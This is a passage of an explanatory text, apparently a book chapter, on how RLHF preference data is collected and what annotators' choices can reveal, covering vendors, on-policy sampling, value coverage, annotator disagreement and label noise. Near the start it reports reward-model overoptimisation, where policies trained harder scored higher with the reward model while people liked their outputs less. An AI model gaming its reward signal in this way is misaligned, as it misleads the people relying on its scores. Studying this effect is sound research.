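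A reward model learns to judge only the kinds of difference that appear in its training data. Early in the policy's training, annotators might compare a reply that gives a panicking user usable advice with one that goes off topic. Later, the policy gives usable advice every time. A reward model trained mostly on the earlier pairs then has little basis for choosing between two usable replies when one is kinder.

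Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against the same early reward model, letting some move further than others from the starting model to raise their scores. People liked the summaries better after a little optimisation, but with more optimisation they liked them less, even as the reward model predicted that they would like them more. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's choices. The team attributed this to the model's limited capacity and the small, narrow set of comparisons it was trained on.

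They therefore kept collecting comparisons. They had no systematic plan for which models to sample from and chose whatever seemed best at the time. They trained their first reward model on about 10,800 comparisons and their last on about six times as many, including some 14,700 with at least one summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Most of the comparisons did not involve such a policy, and more than two fifths included the Reddit poster's own summary. Similarly, most of the responses in InstructGPT's data came from models trained only to imitate the contractors' written examples.

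Anthropic went further by updating its models weekly with new comparisons. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models became less accurate when both responses were good. Good responses were rare in the data and tended to get similar scores, and they may also be harder to tell apart. Comparisons collected from the improved models added more pairs of good responses. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting policies, though the crowdworkers had probably improved during the project too. A controlled experiment that held the amount of data fixed supported the team's conclusion that the fresh data helped.

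Lambert cites later research in which on-policy data worked better than popular datasets that pool responses from many models, but adds that the need for on-policy data is not well documented. HelpSteer3-Preference, whose responses come from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, suggests that pooled data can still be useful. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on it that beat the previous best by about 10 percentage points on two tests, then used these reward models to train policies. But the tests use fixed responses, so they can't measure whether a reward model stays accurate as training on its scores changes a policy's responses.

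### Buying comparisons from vendors

Developers can't buy on-policy data ready-made, because their own model has to write the responses first. Most hire a vendor, a company that recruits and manages annotators, to label the responses. Lambert says a typical contract lasts about six weeks. The developer and the vendor first agree on detailed instructions, including how to handle awkward cases. The vendor then delivers the data in weekly batches.

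Developers use the first batches to find misunderstandings and expect to throw much of that data away. They hope to see the data improve the model by the fourth or fifth week. If it hasn't, the contract still continues, and annotators keep comparing responses from a model that the developers no longer trust. Large developers repeat the process many times. Meta, for example, collected data for its Llama 2 models in 14 stages.

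A small contract of this kind costs about $500,000. Larger contracts vary widely in price. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that never contributed to a finished model. In 2023, LMSYS repeated an outside estimate that Meta had spent about $8 million on preference data for Llama 2.

Research teams can collect preference data for much less. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) reports a total cost of $40,000 for a summarization project, including human evaluations. Its annotators, hired through the vendor Surge AI, compared pairs of summaries and also wrote comments and ideal summaries. PRISM's 1,500 participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average, for a total of about £16,000. But they needed no special qualifications and received no guidelines on what makes a good response. A vendor's price also has to cover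 finding, training and checking annotators, who may need a degree or professional experience.

OpenAI's 2020 summarization data took thousands of hours of labeling and much of the researchers' own time. Because this was so expensive, Stiennon and colleagues could not also have people spend an equal amount of time writing good summaries for a model to imitate. Their results therefore don't show whether collecting comparisons was the best use of the annotators' time.

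Lambert reports that some vendors supplied what they had promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action. Vendors have limited numbers of annotators and tend to serve large or prestigious customers first. Customers have to book work on mathematics and programming weeks ahead because it is in high demand. Vendors' standard contracts often forbid customers to publish the data they buy, which may be one reason why so few large human datasets are public.

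The choice of vendor may affect the labels too. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Scale AI supplied the annotators for general, scientific and programming prompts, and a company called Translated supplied those for prompts in languages other than English. All of them used the same scale, on which one response could be slightly better, better or much better than the other. Scale AI's annotators most often called one response "better", while the combined scores from Translated's annotators clustered around no difference. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI trains people to give firmer judgments. They also suggest that the models' responses to the multilingual prompts may have differed less because those prompts were older and easier. Since each vendor handled different prompts, the effect of the vendor can't be separated from the effect of the prompts.

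### Human labels beside AI labels

A language model can replace human annotators, as GPT-4 did for UltraFeedback. Lambert writes that many teams new to RLHF now rely on AI labels or ready-made reward models to avoid collecting human data.

Wang and colleagues argued in 2025 that human labels were still worth collecting. A dataset labeled by GPT-4 can be only as accurate as GPT-4, which scored 86.0% on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. The best reward models trained on human choices scored much higher. GPT-4 also tends to prefer its own responses. But the same paper calls RewardBench outdated, partly because GPT-4 had decided which answers counted as correct for some of the benchmark's prompts. And GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its score is weak evidence of how today's models would compare with human annotators.

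Wang and colleagues note that researchers who train models with automatic checks still stress that human feedback is important for other tasks. They give the example of an engaging story, which readers may judge by its creativity, pace or plot.

They also point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data in 2025, even though these companies had access to the strongest models. This is good evidence that the companies find human work worth paying for, but weaker evidence that they are paying for preference data, because specialists can do other kinds of annotation. According to Lambert, the other main uses of human data in 2026 are writing prompts for post-training and working on tasks that are difficult for the best models.

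According to Lambert, the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and the collection of human data is one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. Professional annotators produce the datasets for the most popular models, but outsiders can't tell how many comparisons they make, what instructions they follow or how often an AI label replaces theirs. As of 2026, no model with downloadable weights comes with both its complete human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it.

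Researchers studying what can be learned from preference data therefore have to rely mainly on the public datasets. Several of these contain responses from models that are now years out of date, and the annotators, instructions and prompts used for current commercial models may be quite different.

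## What the offered responses let a dataset measure

Annotators can choose only between the responses they are shown. Inferring values from their choices therefore depends first on how the developer obtained the prompts and responses.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, write a preference dataset as the product of three probability distributions. With $x$ for the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for the responses and $\ell$ for the label,

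$$P(x, y_1, y_2, \ell) = P(x)\; P(y_1, y_2 \mid x)\; P(\ell \mid x, y_1, y_2)$$

The prompt distribution $P(x)$ depends on who writes the prompts and what instructions they are given. The response distribution $P(y_1, y_2 \mid x)$ depends on which models answer and how the developer runs them. The label distribution $P(\ell \mid x, y_1, y_2)$ reflects the annotators' preferences, conditional on the pair they were shown. If the models never produce a certain kind of pair, the dataset contains no information about how people would choose between those two responses.

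Movva and colleagues define a dataset's measurable preferences as the features that differ between its paired responses. This definition doesn't depend on labels, so a developer can check what a dataset can measure before paying anyone to annotate it.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one, such as a reminder that healing takes time. Suppose the model writes only secular replies, and a religious annotator has to compare two of them. The annotator will pick the better one, perhaps because it is gentler, and a secular annotator may well pick the same one for the same reason. The religious annotator could record the wish for a reply that affirms their faith only in a comment or an edit, because a tie or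 low ratings for both replies wouldn't show it either.

Collecting more labels on the same replies doesn't measure preferences for replies that weren't offered. With a million labels comparing two secular replies, a reward model could estimate the difference between their scores very precisely, but it would still have to extrapolate the score of a religious reply from other comparisons.

The missing kind of response is usually rare rather than absent. If 4% of a model's replies to grieving users are religious and the developer samples two at a time, about 8% of pairs contain one religious and one secular reply. That is roughly 770 useful pairs in a dataset of 10,000 pairs, but only about 15 in a dataset of 200.

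### What 15,000 people chose

To check whether this problem affects real datasets, Zhang and colleagues, mostly at Meta, needed to know which differences people care about and whether models' responses contain them. They used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey. Inglehart and Welzel used factor analysis to look for a few underlying scales that account for people's answers to many questions, such as how important God is in their lives and whether abortion is ever justifiable.

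One dimension runs from traditional to secular-rational values. People with traditional values place importance on religion, family ties, deference to authority and national pride, while people with secular-rational values give these less weight and are more accepting of social change. The other dimension runs from survival to self-expression values. People with survival values put economic and physical security first and tend to have little trust in outsiders. People with self-expression values favour personal autonomy, tolerance, protecting the environment and having a say in decisions.

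The team first ran an exploratory study with about 200 people in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between prepared responses to ten prompts and, for four more, wrote the response they would have liked. Of the four candidate dimensions, which included individualism versus collectivism and views on gender roles, the two from Inglehart and Welzel separated people's preferences best.

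For the main survey, the polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each country, matched to the national population on characteristics such as age, gender, education and region. The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for story ideas or help with a budget. Llama 3.3, a Meta language model, wrote several short answers to each prompt from different perspectives on one dimension. The researchers picked three of these by hand, usually one from each end of the dimension and one balanced answer, and added Llama's ordinary answer as a fourth option. About 70% of the 60 sets of answers varied along one of the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions.

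Each participant saw 20 sets of answers and picked a favourite from each. A secular-rational or self-expression answer counted as 1, a balanced one as 0.5 and a traditional or survival one as 0. A person's score on each dimension was the average of their chosen answers. In every country, many people scored towards each end of both dimensions, and the spread of scores was similar across countries.

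The scores leave out every choice of Llama's ordinary answer, which people picked 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Zhang and colleagues excluded these choices because the ordinary answer usually leaned secular-rational or towards self-expression, which gave those values two of the four options. The scores therefore describe how people chose among slanted answers after passing over the ordinary one. With the ordinary answer included, scores shifted towards self-expression, though many people in each country still leaned towards survival values.

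The exclusion also leaves few choices per person. About 14 of a participant's 20 sets concerned the two dimensions, but after the exclusion a typical American's position on both scales is based on five or six choices in total. Someone who picked at random among the three slanted answers could easily land at either end of a scale, so some of the spread must be noise. Random picking would also produce roughly the same overall pattern, with a single peak near "balanced". The similarity between countries is another reason for caution, because these dimensions separate countries clearly in the World Values Survey. Zhang and colleagues suggest that everyday, non-political prompts don't bring out national differences. Many participants may also have been choosing on other grounds.

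Although the researchers tried to choose sets whose answers were distinct and equally plausible, in some sets a choice is weak evidence of the participant's values. In the set on changing a flat tyre, none of the three slanted answers contains any instructions, and only Llama's ordinary answer mentions loosening the lug nuts. In the set on how mitochondria came to be part of human cells, the traditional answer credits "the divine hand that guides the intricate workings of nature", which a religious biology teacher might well reject. The exploratory study partly addresses this objection, because participants there also wrote their own ideal answers, and the same two dimensions stood out.

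### What 21 models wrote

Zhang and colleagues gave the same prompts to 21 models from 2024 and early 2025, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and Llama, and collected 20 answers per prompt from each. They used GPT-4o to compare every answer with the balanced answer that participants had seen and judge which was more secular-rational or more self-expressive. This placed the models on the same scales as the participants.

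In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the corner that combines secular-rational and self-expression values. To compare them with people, the researchers took the lowest model score on each dimension and found that only 41% of people scored at least that high on both. The other 59% had chosen answers that were, on average, more traditional or more survival-oriented than those of any model. The 41% figure would probably be higher if the survey scores included the ordinary Llama answers that people often picked.

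The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly. In Hindi, some moved towards traditional and survival values. For example, a small Llama model's introduction to a paper on Wikipedia stressed civic engagement and inclusivity in English, but free access, accuracy and saving time in Hindi. Most preference datasets are almost entirely in English, where the models were most alike.

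The AI judge can make mistakes, and it was tested on hand-picked answers that differed clearly, which made the test easier than its real task. On those answers it matched the researchers' label 80–84% of the time for the traditional dimension and 88–91% for the survival dimension. Random errors are very unlikely to have put all 21 models in the same corner, but a systematic error could have, if the judge tends to treat any plain answer as secular. The researchers' own labels follow this pattern in the set on how computers work, where the answer labeled secular-rational simply describes hardware and software, while the traditional one compares a computer to a loom. So part of what the study calls a "monoculture" may be a shared habit of giving plain explanations. The consequence for a preference dataset is much the same, because a religious annotator who is offered two plain explanations cannot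 express a preference for anything else.

### Why more randomness didn't help

A language model writes one token at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how random each choice is. At zero the model always takes the most probable token, and at one it draws each token with the probability the model assigned it. Developers often sample candidate responses at a high temperature to make them differ. Zhang and colleagues tried zero, one and a setting in between, and found that higher temperatures didn't reliably produce responses with a wider range of values.

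Their samples suggest why. Given the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", GPT-4o wrote four replies at a temperature of one, all of which begin "Of course!" and ask what is on the user's mind. The randomness changed the wording but not the attitude to procrastination.

Across the survey prompts, a set of four responses sampled in this way included at least one traditional response only 15% of the time, on average, and at least one survival response 30% of the time. If each response has the same independent chance $q$ of being traditional, the chance that a set of $n$ includes one is

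$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

With $n = 4$, a result of 15% means $q$ is about 4%. At that rate, a developer would need 23 responses per prompt to have a 60% chance of including a traditional one, and few annotators would read that many.

Zhang and colleagues got the same coverage with four responses by asking one model to write all four in a single output, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The model writes them in order, so each can differ from those before it. The researchers call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. Coverage of traditional values rose to 60% and of survival values to 53%, although the instruction mentions neither. GPT-4o's replies to the procrastinating user now included one that asked what was keeping the user from starting and another that said life isn't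 all about productivity.

The models could therefore write such responses but rarely did so by default. Even with this instruction, about 40% of sets had no traditional response and nearly half had no survival response.

### Whether a model can learn the missing preference

The next experiment kept the prompts and the labeling rule fixed and changed only the responses. Zhang and colleagues used 5,463 opening prompts from PRISM for training and 608 for testing. They prepared three versions of the dataset. The first had four responses sampled independently from Llama 3.3. The second had PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 models. The third had four responses that Llama 3.3 wrote together when instructed to represent diverse values.

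GPT-4o then labeled each version in the role of an imaginary annotator who cared about a single value and always picked, for example, the most traditional response. This is a best case for learning, since real annotators choose for many reasons at once. The team trained two Llama models on the labels with several methods and used GPT-4o to judge how often the trained model's answers showed more of the chosen value than the original model's. The table gives these win rates for the smaller Llama model trained with direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model. A win rate of 50% means training made no difference.

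| Value the labels favoured | Llama, sampled independently | PRISM's 21 models | Llama, asked for diverse values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

Responses from one model asked to give diverse answers were far more useful than responses from 21 models answering independently. The diverse responses gave the best result in 31 of 32 combinations of value, method and model size. They helped even with secular-rational and self-expression values, which the models already favoured, because measuring a preference for secular answers also requires less secular ones to compare them with.

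Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that standard methods "cannot learn" these preferences from ordinary responses seems too strong, since they report a win rate of 62% for survival values, well above chance. When none of the four responses stood out, they picked one arbitrarily as the winner, so many of the labels were noise. A much larger dataset might contain enough informative sets of responses to overcome this. Measuring a preference takes more data when responses rarely vary in the relevant way, and is impossible only when they never do.

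The judge's mistakes matter less here than in the comparison with people. The judge both supplied the labels and scored the results, so the experiment tests whether a model can learn whatever the judge prefers, and the result depended on the responses. It does not test whether the trained model acquired "secular-rational values" in a sense that people would recognise. When asked whether organic food is healthier than genetically modified food, the small model trained on diverse responses to be secular-rational began "From a scientific standpoint" and called the idea a myth. It also described genetic modification as a natural process that has gone on for millions of years. Without the diverse responses, the same training produced a long list of arguments on both sides. The diverse responses had taught the model to sound like an advocate for science, with some loss of accuracy.

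Zhang and colleagues use only two dimensions and don't claim that these cover human values. The negative result doesn't require that they do. If choices among ordinary responses barely reveal a preference for religious over secular answers, one of the broadest differences between people, they are unlikely to reveal many finer differences. The positive result is weaker, as the researchers acknowledge, because better coverage of these two dimensions doesn't show that the method helps with others.

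### PRISM and Community Alignment

The team then used the new method to collect a full dataset, Community Alignment. In it, 3,603 annotators in the same five countries made 233,319 choices, each time picking one of four responses. Two thirds of the choices are in languages other than English. Llama 3.3 wrote all the responses. In the first turn of each conversation, three responses came from the request for diverse values and one was an ordinary answer. In later turns, all four came from the request.

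Annotators received the same guidance as PRISM's participants, which was to talk to the model about something important to them or that represented their values. Movva and colleagues compared the English parts of the two datasets using an automated method that finds recurring differences between responses to the same prompt. (Smitha Milli is an author of both papers, so this is not a fully independent check.)

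PRISM's responses differed mostly in style, tone and whether the model answered at all. On abortion, for example, one response might give substantive information while another declined. An annotator with strong views on abortion could indicate whether and how neutrally a chatbot should discuss it, but had less opportunity to express the views themselves. Community Alignment's responses were more uniform in style but varied in content. They differed in whether they mentioned environmental issues or social justice, whether they offered practical steps or advice about one's state of mind, and whether they recommended luxury or budget options. Many of these differences lie outside the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions, which is some evidence that asking for diverse values broadens a dataset beyond those dimensions.

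Movva and colleagues say that the contrast likely comes from how each dataset's responses were sampled. The prompts probably contributed too. About 69% of Community Alignment's conversations open with a prompt prepared in advance, and the researchers told the model that drafted these prompts to avoid subjects including politics, health and civil rights. PRISM encouraged people to raise contentious subjects, which models most often decline to discuss. PRISM's responses came from 21 models with different styles and policies on refusal, while Community Alignment's came from one. The training experiment is better evidence that the responses themselves make a difference, because it kept the prompts fixed.

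Prompting a model for diverse responses can also produce responses that express values irrelevant to the request. Annotators in Community Alignment tended to reject responses that stressed sustainability. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that they did so mainly because sustainability had nothing to do with what the user had asked. If someone asks for a good restaurant and one reply dwells on organic sourcing, an annotator who rejects that reply may still care about the environment. The responses differ in the values they express, as the first step requires, but they also differ in relevance, and we can't tell from the label which difference led to the choice.

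Measuring more preferences conflicts with developers' reasons for using on-policy data. If a policy almost never writes religious replies, it will almost never produce a pair that tests whether people prefer them. Asking the policy to express diverse values produces such pairs, but they contain text it would seldom write unasked.

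## Disagreement between annotators and changes of mind

Even if the candidate responses differ in ways that people care about, the second step from choices to values requires the annotator to have a stable preference between them and the label to record it. Developers can seldom check this directly, because most preference datasets contain one label per comparison and very few have the same person judge a comparison twice.

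Annotators who judge the same comparison often disagree. Suppose four annotators compare the warm and blunt replies to the user who panicked about a presentation, and three pick the warm one. The fourth annotator's label is "blunt" whether they clicked the wrong button, liked blunt advice, took "more helpful" to mean "quicker to act on", or saw no difference and had to pick something.

| Why the annotator picked the blunt reply | Likely choice on the same pair next week | What a developer could do |
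|---|---|---|
| A slip | Warm | Collect more labels and outvote it |
| A taste for blunt advice | Blunt | Keep the label as a real preference |
| A different reading of "helpful" | Blunt, unless the instructions change | Rewrite the instructions |
| No preference | Either | Offer a tie, or discard the label |

*Beyond Consensus* (2026) groups the causes of disagreement by whether they arise in the data, the task or the annotator. It also separates random from systematic variation, since a model can learn only the systematic kind. Slips and indifference mostly add random variation, while differences in taste and interpretation add systematic variation. The causes can also combine, as when people from different groups read an ambiguous sentence differently.

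### How often annotators agree

An agreement rate depends on how many options the annotators had, how similar the responses were and who was judging. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues had contractors pick the best of four texts and sent 5% of the questions to five people each. Two contractors picked the same text 38% of the time when asked for the most positive continuation of a story, and 46% of the time when asked for the best summary of a Reddit post. Two of the researchers agreed with each other on 62% and 61% of a sample of these questions. (The paper's main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and contractors, but the full breakdown in its appendix puts that at 44% and 38%.)

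Later projects mostly report agreement on pairs, where random picking already gives 50% instead of 25%. To compare the two, let $a$ be the agreement rate and $c$ the rate that random picking would give. The share of the possible improvement over chance that annotators achieved is

$$\frac{a-c}{1-c}$$

which is 0 for random picking and 1 for perfect agreement. The table ignores ties.

| Who agreed with whom | Options | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
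|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors, story continuations, 2019 | 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
| Contractors, Reddit summaries, 2019 | 4 | 46% | 0.28 |
| Researchers, story continuations, 2019 | 4 | 62% | 0.49 |
| Researchers, Reddit summaries, 2019 | 4 | 61% | 0.48 |
| Researchers, OpenAI summarization, 2020 | 2 | 73% | 0.46 |
| Crowdworkers and researchers, HH-RLHF, 2022 | 2 | 63% | 0.26 |
| InstructGPT contractors who labeled training data, 2022 | 2 | 72.6% | 0.45 |
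| InstructGPT contractors who labeled none of it, 2022 | 2 | 77.3% | 0.55 |

The researchers' 62% in 2019 and 73% in 2020 represent almost the same level of agreement. The 2019 contractors, who worked under a system built for very fast turnaround, did much worse. The similarity of the texts they compared, many of which came from a single model, can't explain the gap, because the researchers judged texts from the same set. The researchers had written the instructions and probably shared an understanding of the task that a short list of criteria and about 100 examples didn't fully convey.

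OpenAI hired the second group of InstructGPT annotators without screening them. They agreed with one another more often than the screened group did, so annotators evidently did not need to be screened to agree that often.

Newer datasets with several labels per comparison also contain a lot of disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* counted a comparison as disputed if annotators preferred different responses, leaving out cases where nobody had more than a slight preference. It found that 39% of MultiPref's comparisons and 24% of HelpSteer2's were disputed. In 11% and 15% of comparisons respectively, each response had at least one annotator who thought it significantly better. Agreement, corrected for chance and with partial credit for near misses, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. The public version of HelpSteer2 contains fewer disputes than these figures suggest, because NVIDIA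 left out samples with high disagreement.

Annotators can agree 73% of the time for different reasons, and this rate doesn't imply that 27% of the labels are wrong. If a share $p$ of annotators prefers the first response, two annotators chosen at random agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. This is about 73% if every comparison splits annotators 84 to 16. The rate would also be 73% if everyone agreed on 46% of comparisons and chose at random on the rest. The first case might reflect a minority with different tastes, while in the second, more than half the labels would record no preference.

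### Asking the same person again

A repeat test can help tell these cases apart, because someone with a minority taste should make the same choice again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small repeat test. The study tested whether people like chatbot answers that draw on stored information about them. Participants saw two answers to a question they had previously asked ChatGPT, one written with access to their personal details and one without. They rated which answer they would rather receive on a five-point scale, with "about the same" in the middle.

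Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 pairs (68%). When they had first called an answer "much better", they preferred it again in 34 of 46 cases (74%), compared with 17 of 29 (59%) when they had called it "slightly better". A person who had an 80% chance of choosing one particular answer each time, regardless of their earlier choice, would also repeat their choice 68% of the time.

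This is a low rate given how much the study did to make the choices easy. Participants judged answers to their own questions, so they didn't have to guess what the user wanted or consider anyone else's tastes. The researchers had also picked, from each person's 100 pairs, the 15 in which the answers differed most. However, a participant who made the small change from "slightly better" to "about the same" would count as having failed to repeat the choice. Some may also have wanted something different from the answer three days later.

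The test is too small to estimate the rate precisely. The margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way even if the 75 judgments were independent, and judgments from the same person are not. The gap between strong and slight preferences is in the expected direction but could be due to chance. The researchers still acted on it by dropping the slight preferences and training and testing their reward model on 291 clear ones. In the full study, participants chose "about the same" in 148 of 821 judgments, and a forced choice would have recorded those 148 as preferences.

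### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues think this problem runs through much of RLHF. In a 2026 ICML position paper, they argue that many labels don't record a preference at all, drawing on about sixty years of research on how people answer surveys and make decisions.

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political question, asked months apart, were often barely correlated. On some issues the answers were essentially random, which suggested that many people had no opinion to measure. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Jon Krosnick, who studies survey methods, later explained that people answer anyway because they want to cooperate or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can dramatically change the distribution of answers, but annotators making a forced choice don't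 have that option.

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often construct their preferences when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind, instead of consulting a ready-made ranking. In experiments he published with Sarah Lichtenstein in 1971, people chose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they had turned down. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people choose differently when they hear of a 90% survival rate than when they hear of the equivalent 10% mortality rate. The answers in such experiments are sincere and carry some information about what the person cares about, but a change of wording can change them. An annotator who first notices the user's panic may pick the warm reply, but may pick the blunt one on a day when the deadline stands out.

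The Bradley-Terry model arguably already allows for choices that vary with context. Someone who would choose the warm reply in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for it, which a reward model can learn. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this where the contexts bring out different legitimate considerations. But they object that the same 75% could come from someone with no preference who is easily swayed by phrasing or response order, and developers wouldn't want a model to learn from that.

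They treat different readings of the instructions as a separate problem. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each could answer consistently, so asking them again would not reveal the problem. Personalising the model would be a poor response, because the annotators might agree completely once the instructions defined "helpful".

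Ghafouri and colleagues think people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. They expect these faults to be most common in abstract or value-laden judgments.

### Repeated ratings in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for pairs of near-identical exchanges that the same participant had rated at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They report 136 such pairs among 683 candidates, or 20%. They also report that the median participant was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs. That doesn't fit the first figure, but it does fit a much larger pool in the paper's robustness checks, where 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (55%) count as inconsistent. That pool probably consists mainly of different responses to the same opening message, which people had good reason to score differently, so the 56% is poor evidence that people's preferences are unstable.

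The 136 cases have the same problem to a lesser degree, since only 65 of them involve identical responses to identical prompts. Of those, Ghafouri and colleagues kept the 44 in which the model was also the same and sorted them by hand.

| Classification | Cases | Example | One person's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A standard greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
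| Measurement artifact | 4 | A response that only repeats the prompt | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63 and 85 |

One participant scored the same reply to "Hello" ("Hi there! How can I help you today?") 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions, and it is hard to think of a view about greetings that would explain this. Another participant gave scores of 89 and 15 to the same accurate explanation of whether one may bury a geocache (a container that hobbyists hide for others to find).

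All 44 cases were selected because the scores differed, so the 25 non-attitudes are 57% of these inconsistencies, not 57% of PRISM's labels. The sorting also depended on whether the researchers could imagine anyone having a preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that all 18 greetings and similar exchanges were classed as non-attitudes. Only four of the 44 cases concerned contested values, and none of them was classed as a non-attitude. The PRISM evidence therefore suggests that people's scores for trivial exchanges are unreliable, but it does little to support the paper's larger concern about value-laden ones.

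The scores may also exaggerate how unstable the underlying preferences are. Ziegler and colleagues at first asked contractors for ratings from 1 to 10 and found that the ratings drifted as the model's texts changed. In PRISM, a score might depend on how good the other responses to the same message were. Someone who scored a greeting 10 in one conversation and 100 in another might still pick it over a given alternative every time.

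### Harm ratings in PluriHarms

The second dataset, from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), contains ratings of prompts rather than choices between responses. Its 100 annotators rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 for a question about the weather in Seattle to 100 for a question about trafficking children. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's ratings of seven pairs of similar prompts. In 240 of 673 cases (36%), the two ratings were at least 15 points apart.

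In four of the seven pairs, however, the researchers thought one prompt was worse than the other. For example, one prompt asked for a description of children tormenting a stray cat, and the other asked for a more graphic account of its injuries and decline. According to the researchers' more detailed coding, in about 106 of the 240 cases the person rated the worse prompt more than 15 points higher, as expected. Excluding these cases lowers the rate of inconsistency to about 20%.

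The other three pairs are a better test because the researchers judged that the prompts differed only in wording. Here 17% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise its power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. A 100-point difference is hard to defend, but a single researcher decided that the two requests were equivalent, and annotators rated the first request 15 points higher on average, perhaps because it sounds more like sabotage. On a pair of harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, only 5% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart.

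The paper's abstract also reports that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Here, "inconsistent" instead describes people whose ratings vary widely between different prompts on the same theme, such as child harm. For each theme, the researchers measured this by dividing the variance of a person's ratings within the theme by the variance they would expect in a random set of that person's ratings.

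Wide variation in an annotator's ratings could reflect careful judgment. Li and colleagues built PluriHarms by having a language model rewrite thousands of prompts at 11 levels of harm, from benign to unambiguously harmful, and then selecting 150 across those levels. An annotator who rates a mild prompt about children at 10 and a dangerous one at 95 will have a higher ratio than one who rates both at 95. This may partly explain why the "consistent" half of the annotators gave ratings 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret that result as a bias towards permissiveness among unstable annotators.

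The reversals come from a simulation that drew five annotators at a time and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. Drawing only from the consistent half reversed 17 of the 150 verdicts (11%), and drawing only from the inconsistent half reversed 11. The 18.6% figure appears to be the sum of the two, which would overstate the effect of removing inconsistent annotators. Many verdicts were bound to be close, because Li and colleagues aimed to take nearly two thirds of the prompts from the three middle levels of harm. The simulation didn't include a random half of the annotators for comparison, so it doesn't show how many verdicts would change regardless of who was left out.

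Some of the disagreement in PluriHarms reflects who the annotators were. Li and colleagues found that people who had experienced more toxicity online gave higher harm ratings, while men, liberals and people with more education gave lower ones. Demographic and psychological traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the researchers allowed traits to interact, compared with 27% for features of the prompts. These effects are small, but careless mistakes and random choices wouldn't correlate with education or politics.

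### Whether the noise averages out

Developers can reply that a reward model doesn't need every label to be right, because errors should cancel out over thousands of comparisons if they are random. Shen and colleagues tested this by swapping "chosen" and "rejected" at random in four public datasets, including HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. With 30% of the labels swapped, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy on test data.

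The arithmetic behind this is simple. If a share $p$ of the original labels favours the warm reply, and the researchers swap a share $f$ of all labels at random, the share favouring the warm reply becomes

$$p(1-f)+(1-p)f=\tfrac{1}{2}+(1-2f)\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

With $p$ at 0.8 and $f$ at 0.3, this is 62%. The warm reply still gets most of the labels, and accuracy depends only on which reply gets the most. An annotator with no preference who picks at random agrees with the original label half the time, so swapping 30% of labels has the same effect as replacing 60% of them with random picks. By this reasoning, a reward model could learn which reply people prefer even if most labels were non-attitudes.

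The noise still makes the preference for the warm reply harder to detect. The reply's lead over an even split shrinks from 30 points to 12, and detecting the smaller lead with the same confidence takes about six times as many labels. Shen and colleagues also found that the reward models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50% as they swapped more labels. They describe the datasets as extremely robust to noise, which seems too strong for the worst case. A reward model that starts at 70% accuracy and keeps 79% of it ends up at 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

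The more important limit is that the swaps were random. If the annotators with no preference tend to pick whichever reply sounds more confident, their labels won't cancel out. Collecting more of them will only train the reward model to match more precisely how much confident wording sways people. If the two requests are equivalent, the reactor prompts are an example of a shift that averaging wouldn't remove.

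Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting annotators by consistency would improve a reward model. Their paper gives developers a reason to test for unstable labels, but no evidence that removing them helps. The averaging argument concerns what a reward model can learn from the labels as a whole. It doesn't establish that any individual annotator had a preference, which the second step requires.

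### What people disagree about

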